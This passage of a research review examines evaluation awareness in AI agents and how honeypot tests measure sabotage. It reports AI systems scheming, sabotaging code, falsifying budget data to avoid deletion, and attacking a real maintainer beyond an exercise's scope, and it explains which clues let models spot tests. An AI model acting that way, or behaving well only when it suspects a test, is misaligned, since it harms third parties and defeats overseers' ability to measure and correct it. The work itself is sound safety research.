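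Feng and colleagues tried to separate these effects in QwQ-32B. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, then fixed each neuron at its average activity in the other sentences. The rate of written mentions was originally between 13% and 52%, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 of these neurons cut it to 1.4% or less, while fixing 5,000 randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

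The model also refused harmful requests less often. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4% even in answers that would not have mentioned a test anyway, so the loss of such mentions cannot explain the drop. With random neurons, the rate was 54.5%.

Many of the neurons turned out to push directly towards refusal as well as towards talk of tests. The researchers therefore ran a version that fixed the neurons but preserved their contribution to refusal. If *A* is the refusal rate in the unaltered model, *B* the rate with the neurons fixed and *C* the rate with the contribution to refusal preserved, the total change splits in two:

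*B* − *A* = (*C* − *A*) + (*B* − *C*)

The second part, *B* − *C*, is the direct effect on refusal and accounted for 48% to 57% of the drop. Feng and colleagues divided the first part according to whether the unaltered model had mentioned a test. Answers that mentioned a test contributed 4% to 10% of the drop, which could be due to chance. Answers that didn't contributed the other 39% to 47%. This share is an upper limit on the effect of unverbalised awareness, because other internal changes may have contributed to it.

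If refusals fell by ten points, about five of those points would reflect the model's weaker tendency to refuse, whatever it believed about the test. Attributing the whole drop to suspicion would at least double suspicion's apparent effect.

These figures concern refusals by one model, whereas honeypot tests are meant to detect sabotage that nobody requested. Whether the same neurons also restrain sabotage is unknown, but a tester who steers an agent away from suspicion and sees more sabotage should consider that the steering may have weakened that restraint. The tester could check by applying the same steering to ordinary tasks in which the agent shows no sign of suspicion. If the agent misbehaves more there too, the steering has probably done more than change whether it thinks it is being tested. Gentler changes may also help, since fixing only 1,000 neurons reduced mentions of tests considerably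 but left refusals close to their original level.

### When suspicion makes conduct worse

The other experiments described so far mostly suggest that suspicion improves behaviour, but Abdelnabi and Salem's results for QwQ-32B do not. Their main experiment used 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, and counted how often a model called the tool that would carry out the task. Each task had two versions, one naming a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other naming an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table gives the results for the versions that named real institutions.

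| Model | Unaltered | Made less suspicious | Made more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more when they were more suspicious. Making Qwen3 more suspicious hardly changed its compliance, but making it less suspicious doubled it. With 150 tasks, the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance, though a 20-point change is unlikely to be. The final version of the paper, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, also reports that the effects vary in size and direction between models. Its title refers to people's tendency to change their behaviour when they know they are being observed.

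For a model, suspecting that someone is grading its conduct is different from suspecting that nothing in the scenario is real. Abdelnabi and Salem measured both on the requests they had used to develop their method. When they made the models more suspicious, the share of answers that treated the scenario as unreal rose from 32% to 71% in QwQ and from 22% to 55% in Distill-Qwen, but only from 31% to 42% in Qwen3. QwQ and Distill-Qwen were also the two models whose compliance increased most. Their greater readiness to treat the scenario as unreal would explain why, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

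Results from the unaltered models support the same explanation. All three complied nearly twice as often when the institution was obviously fictitious. QwQ, for example, complied 70% of the time, compared with 36% for real institutions. A transcript from Test University harms nobody, so complying may have been reasonable. Fake-looking files in a honeypot test could therefore make an agent appear more dangerous than it is. The Gemini models that thought a scenario was testing their deception skills had a third kind of suspicion.

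The results for Qwen3 call for some caution. The model complied at least as often as before whether the change increased or reduced its suspicion, and the changes that reduced suspicion were up to five times as strong as those that increased it. Changes that strong may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Repeating the Qwen3 experiment with random changes of the same strength would help show whether that happened.

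### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

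In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the case. The researchers cut the record off just before the model acted and condensed it into the kind of summary that agents use to continue a long task. They added up to sixteen pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns without internet access, while another program invented the replies to its commands. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

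After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all sixteen insertions. When the researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 may have used motivated reasoning to conclude that its plan was acceptable. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments about the maintainer and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness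 should have produced some errors in the other direction.

That is fairly strong evidence of a bias in the model's reasoning. It is less clear that the model's belief had no effect on its behaviour. The researchers changed the information in the summary and checked the belief by asking a separate copy of the model, but a question about harm may prompt thoughts that the working agent never had. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The replay was itself a simulation, so an agent that still believed it was in one was correct. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

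The replay also began with one record in which the model was already about to attack, and the attack rate was so high that a moderate change in the model's inclination would hardly have affected it. Under Heckman and Siegelman's threshold formula, a model three units above the threshold attacks 99.9% of the time, and a model 2.5 units above it still attacks 99.4% of the time. A strong enough statement could change the outcome, since the explicit prohibition reduced the rate to 12%. A replay from an earlier point, before the model had settled on its plan, would better test whether milder information matters.

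Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, since three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Of the seven, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be evaluating its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' improvement. An experiment that changed how strongly Opus 5.5 suspected a test, while keeping the scenario the same, could help settle the disagreement.

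Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. The July incident is a good reason to do so, because Mythos 5 justified attacking a real person by saying that it was in a simulation. The Test University results suggest that a fake-looking scenario may still produce too high a rate of misbehaviour, but testers should not dismiss the behaviour altogether.

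### Pushing the belief on purpose

When human participants guess what an experiment is about and adjust their behaviour, researchers call the resulting changes demand effects. Feng and colleagues compare evaluation awareness to these effects. Since nobody can remove such guesses completely, some researchers deliberately strengthen them to see how much they could change behaviour.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) used 11 standard tasks from behavioural research. They told one group of participants that the researchers expected a high response and another group that the researchers expected a low one. If these hints affect participants more than their own guesses about what the researchers want, the undistorted answer should lie between the two groups' results. On average, those results differed by only about 0.13 standard deviations. In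 *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the hypothesis. Telling them did not change the results, and even paying participants to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect.

Language models may be much more sensitive. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, tested the effect of beginning every prompt with a note saying that it belonged to an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note made nearly all the models tested mention evaluation more often and greatly reduced the bias. Without the note, answers that mentioned an evaluation were only somewhat less biased than the others, so that correlation would have been a poor predictor of the note's effect. The note may also have acted as an instruction, because telling a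 model that someone is testing its behaviour is close to telling it to behave well.

Honeypot testers could use the same approach, though this is an inference from work on people. In the monitor upgrade, a tester might run one version with a note saying the task is a safety test, another with a note saying it is real work, and a third with no note. If the agent sabotages 0.1% of reviews with the test note, 0.5% with the real-work note and 0.4% with no note, its natural suspicion seems to lower the measured rate only slightly. If the rate with the real-work note is instead 3%, there is little reason to trust the measured rate.

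The range is valid only if each note pushes the agent further than its own suspicion does, and in a known direction. De Quidt and colleagues could set the direction by asking for more or less of something, but a note about a test might make an agent careful or make it think that nothing is at stake. It would help to use separate notes, one saying that the agent's conduct is being graded and another saying that every file is invented. An agent may also doubt an unexpected assurance that its work is real, and the model built by Donnelly and colleagues hardly responded to such notes in agent tasks, so testers would have to check in a pilot study that the notes change what the agent believes.

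### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a name to the quantity that all these experiments are trying to estimate. The Evaluation Differential is the rate of a behaviour under test minus its rate in real use:

ED = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>

Here *P*<sub>T</sub> is the average rate of the behaviour across test-like settings, and *P*<sub>D</sub> is the average rate for the same tasks in deployment-like settings. A negative value means that the model shows the behaviour more often in deployment-like settings than in test-like ones. The definition covers any difference in behaviour between the two, whether or not the model recognises the test.

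Their proof that an average score cannot reveal this difference uses two imaginary models. Each model has half of its runs in test-like settings and half in settings like real use. The first model always shows the behaviour in the test-like runs and never in the others, so its average is (1 + 0)/2, or 50%, and its differential is 1. The second shows the behaviour half the time in both settings, so its average is also 50%, but its differential is 0. More runs would make the average more precise but would not distinguish the two models, so the tester has to report the results for each setting separately.

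Most honeypot tests contain no runs from real use, so they provide less evidence than the proof assumes. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a test finds scheming in 5% of runs and the developer claims that the rate in use is no higher than 10%. Other evidence suggests that the differential is −20 percentage points. The rate in use would then be 5% − (−20%), or 25%, and the developer's claim would be false even though the test seemed to support it.

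The dilution formula given earlier would produce the same figures if the model recognised 80% of the tests, never schemed in those, and schemed in a quarter of the runs in which it suspected nothing. No experiment described here has measured so large a difference for scheming. Suppose a model suspected a test in 26% of test runs and 1% of real ones, as might be inferred from Anthropic's figures, and always behaved well when suspicious. The measured rate would then be 0.74/0.99, or about three quarters, of the true rate. This calculation ignores any suspicion that makes a model behave worse, and Anthropic's 26% comes from a coding benchmark that was not a honeypot.

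Some conclusions do not depend on the differential. If an agent sabotages a review during a test, it can do so in those conditions. A low rate of misbehaviour in the test can still support a claim of safety if there is independent reason to think that the test makes misbehaviour more likely than real use does. But if suspicion improves behaviour, a low rate in the test cannot be used to infer a low rate in use.

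Estimating the differential also requires a real setting to compare with the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some tasks exist only as tests, so *P*<sub>D</sub> is undefined for them. For the monitor upgrade, *P*<sub>D</sub> is defined only if engineers actually ask agents to review such changes.

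## Measuring realism against records of real use

A tester who cannot observe how often a model misbehaves in real use can still check whether the model can tell a test from real use. If it can't, it can't choose to behave well only during tests. The measured rate of misbehavior could still be wrong for other reasons, such as an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

### What models write and what they answer

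The simplest check is to search the transcript, the full record of a session, for the model's remarks about being tested. This misses suspicion the model doesn't express, and the count depends on how much of the model's reasoning the tester can read. In the scenarios from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

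Testers can also lower the count of runs in which a model says it is being tested without making the test more realistic. Many recent tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario, plays the user and writes the result of every command the tested model runs. If the tested model says it is in a test, the auditor can go back and try another approach. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 30% of attempts and the auditor makes up to three. Only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of final attempts will contain such a remark, even if the model is just as suspicious. Souly and colleagues therefore report how often these remarks appear in the final attempt, the average over all attempts, and whether any attempt contained one.

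The second method, which Li and colleagues used, is to ask a model whether a finished transcript came from a test. Like Vohra and Ravikiran's multiple-choice question, this method can produce false alarms. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The model sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, which makes gradual improvements in a test's realism hard to see.

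The two methods can give very different answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied both to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 1.2% of runs in one group of such tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real ChatGPT conversations. When they asked a separate copy of the model directly, it called at least 98.9% of every kind of test an evaluation, and 5.38% of the real conversations. For the first group of tests, the share of runs in which the model suspected a test could therefore be almost anywhere between 1% and 99%.

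The model's reasons for calling something a test mostly concerned format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Its false alarms mostly came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with school assignments, both of which are tests in some sense.

The two methods can also rank models' awareness differently, as they did in AISI's comparison of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. With reasoning turned on, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 17.1% of AISI's scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. But when Souly and colleagues asked the two models to distinguish tests from real sessions, Opus 4.5 did as well as Sonnet 4.5 or slightly better.

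### Comparing a test with a real session

In a pairwise comparison, a judge model reads two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and picks which is the test. Because the judge must pick one, a bias toward labeling everything a test distorts the results less than it would if the judge saw one transcript at a time.

Kissane and colleagues built a score, the realism win rate, from such comparisons. They pair each test transcript with every transcript in a set of real ones. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript as the real one. At 0% the judge always spots the test, and at 50% it does no better than guessing. If the judge is right in 62% of pairs, the win rate is 38%.

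The judge may find the right answer for an irrelevant reason, though. If the real transcripts are all short chats and the test is a long coding session, length alone identifies the test. Kissane and colleagues saw signs of this in a variant where the judge had to find one test among many real transcripts. Accuracy far below 50% means the judge can tell the two kinds apart but mislabels them, so it isn't a sign of realism either. Like a direct question, a comparison can't show whether the model would have thought about tests unprompted.

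### AISI's imitation of a coding tool

Early attempts to disguise tests had limited success. *It’s hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reports that editing a set of scheming scenarios made them only modestly more realistic to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the case study AISI published in April 2026, Souly and colleagues went further by changing the scaffold, the software that gives the tested model its instructions and tools. They intercepted the messages that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, and used them to copy its tools and its way of managing long sessions into the scaffold. The auditor still invented the user's messages and the results of commands.

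The researchers then compared three sets of transcripts. The first came from AISI staff using Claude Code for their own work. For the second, a model summarised each of those tasks and the auditor simulated the task in the new scaffold. The third came from sabotage scenarios run in the same scaffold. In these, the tested model acted as a research assistant at an AI company and might, for example, have to help make another model less inclined to preserve itself.

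This design separates two sources of suspicion. The first two sets contain the same kinds of task, so a judge that can tell them apart must be responding to the simulation. Suspicion caused by fake-looking tools, files or users is environment-driven awareness. The sabotage scenarios add task-driven awareness, which is suspicion caused by what the model is asked to do.

On ordinary tasks, the best of the three Claude models tested identified the simulated session only 62% of the time, and most scored below 50%. All three still recognised the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real sessions, often because the situations were so sensitive and the stakes so high. The scaffold did help with those scenarios, since Sonnet 4.5 judged them more realistic than the original Petri versions 74% of the time, but it could not make them look like everyday work. (Human reviewers confirmed no sabotage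 in any of them.)

The 62% may make the scaffold look slightly more realistic than it is. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge read simulated sessions that the judge itself had produced. Li and colleagues found that differences between the models that wrote real transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, and every judge rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The best judge in AISI's comparison was an early version of Opus 4.5, so its own style may have made the simulated sessions harder to tell from real ones.

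Newer models also do better on this comparison. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, took the first user message from 50 real Claude Code sessions, had an auditor simulate the rest, and compared each result with the original. They tried running the tested model inside a real coding program instead of an imitation, and revising each of the auditor's messages for realism. With either change alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, acting as judges, still identified the real session more than 80% of the time. The comparison was stricter than AISI's because both transcripts began with the same request. Some of these runs used the real program, so most of the remaining clues probably lay in what the auditor wrote.

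### Real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues gave the Petri auditor a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and codebases. In their five scenarios, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and make a failing software test pass without changing the test. No fix can make it pass, so the agent has to either admit this or cheat. Satisfying the measure of success without doing the task is called reward hacking.

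Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, tested model and judge. The tests' average win rate against 25 of the first author's Claude Code sessions was 4.6% without the library and 32.8% with it, still well short of 50%. With the library, the judge cited material that was "too clean" much less often. It cited contradictory command results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase was harder for the auditor to keep track of than an invented one.

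The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, but this is only weak evidence that realism has no effect on behaviour. Each condition had 50 audits, so if the model cheated in about half of them, a difference of nearly 20 percentage points could be due to chance. The judge could still identify the more realistic tests two times in three. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

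They also tried a higher-stakes scenario, in which a coding agent learns that a new version will replace it, and the agent can edit the script that will shut it down. They used a mixed set of 30 real transcripts for this scenario, including chats with harmful requests and with users in vulnerable situations. Even with the library, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

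Kissane and colleagues conclude that the task was the main obstacle. They are probably right, but the rewrite also changed the environment. In the original, the agent fetched simple coding problems from a queue that displayed "20 tasks remaining", while in the new version it worked on a multi-stage machine-learning research project. Some of the gain may have come from that more believable setting. Their results on three harmless tasks are clearer, because the library consistently improved realism there.

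### Suspicion that comes with the task

Some real conversations look like tests too. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs in which both transcripts were real, it tended to label the chats with harmful requests as tests and the coding sessions as real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. With a judge like Sonnet 4.5, even a flawless imitation of a harmful conversation would score below 50% against ordinary coding sessions because the request is unusual.

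Audit researchers have a similar problem with rare applicants. In the mortgage study by Balfe and colleagues, a second email from a same-gender couple within a month would have seemed odd however well it was written. The parallel with honeypots is an inference, but one important difference is that loan officers do hear from real same-gender couples, so a researcher can send one such email and stop. An agent may never have had a real chance to disable its own monitor, so a single request could make it suspicious. Lahey and Beasley advise audit researchers to avoid unusual requests, but honeypot testers can't simply do that, because rare and dangerous situations are often the ones they need to study.

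Souly and colleagues accept that task-driven awareness may be unavoidable, but they argue that it does less harm if the same task would also arouse suspicion in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of requests to change its monitor, whether real or simulated. It behaves well when suspicious and sabotages 1% of the rest. It then sabotages 0.4% of requests in both settings, so the test measures the real rate correctly despite the model's suspicion. If fake-looking files make it suspicious of 90% of the simulated requests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%.

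By this reasoning, environment-driven awareness is the more serious problem, and also the one testers can do most about. But the argument holds only if the model's suspicion in real use doesn't change. If companies start routinely giving agents access to their monitors, later models may learn that such requests are usually real. Those models would then lose the suspicion that restrained earlier ones, and the old result would no longer apply.

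### Starting from real work

A tester can start from a record of real work instead of imitating it. *LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) replays sessions of realistic agent work and adds the test request at the end. Its tests cover scheming, sabotage of AI safety research and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. On the paper's measures, which combine written suspicion of being tested with a judge's estimate that a transcript is a test, these tests were much harder to tell from real use than common benchmarks and could come close to real conversations.

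A real history makes the environment more convincing, but it can't make an odd final request ordinary. If an agent has spent an hour repairing a web page and the user suddenly asks it to edit a safety monitor, the request may stand out more than it would have without that history.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, make the transition more gradual. They cut off a real Claude Code session partway through and have an auditor play the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. In one scenario, the agent's login fails when it tries to submit code, and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file. The comparison set had 30 real sessions, ten of which included real misbehaviour so that misbehaviour alone would not identify a test. The win rate was 42% for the continued sessions, 43% for the real sessions they started from,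 and 29% for tests that Petri built from scratch for the same scenarios.

Real sessions won't necessarily score 50% against other real sessions, because the two sets may differ in ways the judge associates with tests. For tests that start from those sessions, 43% is therefore a better target than 50%.

The match between 42% and 43% is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the judge read the real beginning along with the invented ending. The choice of starting session explained 92% of the variation in the tests' scores. A few invented exchanges after a long stretch of real work might hardly affect a judge's overall impression, but the agent has to respond to those exchanges.

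Williams and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on coding work by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judge the real beginning of a session with two possible endings, one real and one in which a model had simulated the results of the agent's commands. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past command results and read-only access to network services. This suggests that a developer with good records can remove most environment-driven clues, at least for a judge as strong as GPT-5.4. The endings contained ordinary work with no added temptation, so the comparison did not test task-driven awareness.

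Greater realism can also weaken a test. In some of Lim and Neo's runs, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, so it had no chance to misuse that login. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor revise each message using the tested model's criticism, GPT-5.5's win rate rose from 1% to 6%, but the auditor also strayed further from its assigned scenario. In the extreme case, a tester could get an excellent realism score by removing the honeypot. Reporting how often the agent encountered the honeypot would guard against this.

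The revisions also changed what the tests provoked. In the original tests, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of taking drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing and had no human to turn to. The more realistic tests did not create that situation, and the behaviour became less common. A tester who saw only the lower rate might wrongly attribute it to a change in how suspicious the model was.

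### Upper bound or stricter test?

Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind report low rates of evaluation awareness in their honeypots in Google's code. They told a reader who asked about pairwise comparison that they had not tried it. They expected it to give higher rates, but regarded those as an upper bound on awareness, and possibly a loose one, because a model can spot a test more easily when it knows that one of two sessions is a test than when it sees the session alone.

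Other researchers put more weight on whether models recognise a test when asked. Ivanov, the first author of *LURE*, found that Petri's countermeasures against evaluation awareness work well at reducing the suspicion models express in writing, but that models still recognise the tests when asked. Ivanov thinks unexpressed suspicion remained. Ahlqvist and colleagues use both measures, treating written remarks as a lower bound on awareness and recognition when asked as closer to an upper bound.

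A simple model shows how loose the upper bound can be. Suppose a judge scores each transcript for how artificial it seems, and the scores of real sessions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of tests have the same spread but a mean of 2. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the transcript with the higher score as the test. The difference between the two scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is right Φ(2/√2), or 92%, of the time, and the win rate is 8%.

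A working agent sees only one session and has to judge it partly by how common it thinks tests are. If it thinks half of all sessions are tests, it should suspect any session that scores above 1, which includes 84% of tests. If it thinks only one session in 100 is a test, it should suspect a session only when the score is at least 99 times as likely to occur in a test as in real work. That raises the threshold to 1 + ln(99)/2, or about 3.3, which only 10% of tests exceed.

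A win rate of 8% is therefore compatible with an agent that suspects 10% of tests and with one that suspects 84%. The DeepMind researchers are right that it doesn't mean the agent recognised 92% of the tests. But an agent that rarely writes that it suspects a test may still suspect many, and nobody knows how common models believe tests to be. A model that has seen many tests in training may expect them often.

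The upper bound can also fail. Li and colleagues point out that a judge might hide its ability to recognise tests, and that nobody has checked whether models answer such questions honestly. An agent may also have more evidence than a judge, because it can run further commands to examine a suspicious environment, while the judge can only read what happened. Apart from these cases, a win rate near parity is more informative than a low one, because an agent busy with other work probably won't notice a test that a capable judge looked for and missed.

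### Indistinguishable to whom, and from what?

The same kind of test can look real to one model and obviously fake to another. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, three Claude models each took the tests and judged them. The table gives the win rates before and after each of the auditor's messages went through eleven rounds of criticism and revision.

| Tested model and judge | Original tests | Revised tests |
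|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% |

Haiku 4.5 picked the test as the real transcript more often than it picked the real one, so its judgments of realism had little to do with what real use looks like. If a tester had used it to judge tests for Opus 4.7, the tests would have seemed more than realistic enough. The judge should be at least as capable as the tested model, and a test that was realistic for one model needs checking again for that model's successor.

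The choice of real transcripts matters just as much. Kissane and colleagues worried that their first author's everyday sessions had such low stakes that the judge could spot the test by picking whichever transcript seemed more dangerous. The monitor upgrade should therefore be compared with real reviews of safety software. If those reviews score 35% against ordinary coding sessions, the honeypot should aim for 35% against the same sessions. If the company has no such reviews, it can use ordinary tasks to check the environment, as AISI did, but it has no record to check the task against.

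How closely a test must match real use depends on whether the remaining clues that it is a test affect behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. Ivanov made a highly realistic benchmark less realistic and saw no change in models' behaviour, but mentions another study in which a similar change did affect it. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero, though the reduction in nudges alone might explain the drop.

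A honeypot tester could run the same scenario at several levels of realism, with win rates of perhaps 10%, 25% and 40%. If the sabotage rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4% as realism increases, it may be higher still at parity. If the sabotage rate stays the same, the remaining clues probably have little effect on most models. However, a model that misbehaves only when it is nearly certain that a task is real could also produce this result.

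## Honeypots in real codebases, checked against a real incident

Testers who want a scenario to match real work can build it in the company's own code. Krakovna and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind and published their results in May 2026. Their honeypots are coding tasks in the codebases that Google's alignment researchers use, and one closely resembles the monitor upgrade described earlier.

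### Honeypots with nothing planted

The tests take two forms. One is a code review, in which the model could slip a fault into the edits it proposes. In the other, an agent gets a task such as adding a feature and works with ordinary developer tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which its edits can't reach Google's real systems. The team planted no vulnerabilities. A misaligned model has an opportunity because it is working on code that oversees AI models.

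Testers have less control over the temptation in real code, where it is largely whatever the task happens to offer. When they write the files themselves, they can make the temptation stronger or weaker and see how the rate changes.

The team tested preview versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Flash, and none of them schemed under ordinary instructions. The team then added two kinds of text to the instructions. "Agency" prompts encouraged the model to think about its own situation or to pursue goals with determination. Goal prompts gave it a hidden aim, such as winning legal personhood for language models. With agency prompts alone, scheming was rare and occurred only in Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two of the ten prompts. Both were written to heighten the model's awareness of its situation. Gemini 3.0 Pro often ignored the added text.

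To check that the tests could catch a scheming model, the researchers built prompted model organisms from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These schemed more often than the unprompted model in every honeypot. All the models schemed most often in honeypots where the code monitors models like the one being tested. There is no obvious reason for ordinary coding mistakes to cluster there, so the tests seem to detect purposeful behaviour.

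The check is less convincing evidence of how models with their own goals would behave. The models seldom wrote that they suspected a test, but when they did, the added prompts were usually the cause, so the organisms were probably more suspicious than the ordinary models they stood in for. That suspicion may have caused some of their sabotage, because models schemed more when they assumed the test measured their ability to scheme or the tester expected them to want to survive. The organisms show that an agent can use these opportunities and that the graders can recognise sabotage, but a model with its own goal and no prompt urging it on might behave more cautiously.

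### Any goal will do

*AutoHoney*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests how much of an organism's behaviour comes from the text it reads. The researchers built software that generates honeypots in production codebases and varies them systematically. They gave models a conflicting goal through the instructions, planted documentation or cues in the code.

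Three things strongly predicted scheming: whether the model had such a goal, how severe the threat to that goal was, and how broad the model's task was. Urgency had little effect. Having a goal mattered more than what the goal was, and models schemed at substantial rates to promote mechanical pencils as well as to support environmental causes or library funding.

If the models had been weighing these goals against values of their own, environmental protection should have affected their behavior much more than pencils. It seems more likely that they adopted whatever goal the text supplied. That is also a risk, since an agent may read documentation that outsiders can edit. But a high scheming rate in a prompted organism is poor evidence about the separate risk that a model will act on a goal it already had.

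The effect of task breadth is also ambiguous. An agent with a broad task can hide sabotage among many legitimate edits, but it has more chances to make honest mistakes. Separating sabotage from mistakes would require an equally broad control scenario without the goal.

### What the simulated rates depend on

Krakovna's team also ran Petri-style tests, in which an auditor model simulates the agent's surroundings. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) describes 17 scenarios that give an agent some incentive for sabotage. In some, a misaligned agent could use sabotage to protect itself or gain power. In others, sabotage would help the agent finish a legitimate task in a way the user would not want.

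Petri's standard auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and sometimes writes the start of the agent's response, including misaligned reasoning. The DeepMind team thought this made the results a poor measure of the agent's propensity to misbehave, so they compared an auditor that only simulates the setting with one that pushes the agent towards sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs with the first and up to 8% with the second.

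Lindner and colleagues attribute many of these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the model role-plays too much and pursues the task too single-mindedly. When Gemini took a scenario for fiction, it tended to play the misaligned AI the story seemed to require. These are still failures, but a model that misbehaves because it thinks it is in a story might behave well in real use.

The team used another agent, the investigator, to find out what set off the misbehaviour. It rebuilds a case as a fixed scenario in which the misbehaviour recurs, then changes one element at a time. In one scenario, Gemini's task was to summarise a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace Gemini, and it sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the rate fell to 0.2%.

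This is much like changing the name on a résumé, and the result is just as hard to interpret. A threat gives the model a motive to protect itself, but it also resembles the opening of a familiar story about a rebellious AI. The investigator found that removing the phrases "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" also lowered the rate. Neither phrase gives the model anything to gain from sabotage, which supports the explanation that the model is following the story. However, the first phrase might also encourage the model to act more independently.

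Researchers at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme in London, found a similar sensitivity. They built four realistic settings and ran most of them 100 times for each model. The agents almost never schemed, even when they had the most to gain. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which falsified data in 3 of 100 runs of a budget scenario. The models mentioned that they might be in a test in at most 2% of runs, so suspicion they voiced is unlikely to explain the low rates.

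Prompts written to encourage agency raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate in the budget scenario from 3% to 91%. The researchers also tried passages from the instructions of commercial AI products. Most had little effect, but one from the Comet browser raised the rate to 59%, and the model cited the passage's wording to justify the deception. The researchers then kept that passage and varied the rest of the scenario.

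| Change to the budget scenario | Runs with scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| No threat of deletion | 3% |
| Agent's analysis is not decisive | 7% |
| Agent has no tool for editing files | 7% |
| Agent has no tools at all | 63% |
| All incentives at their lowest | 1% |

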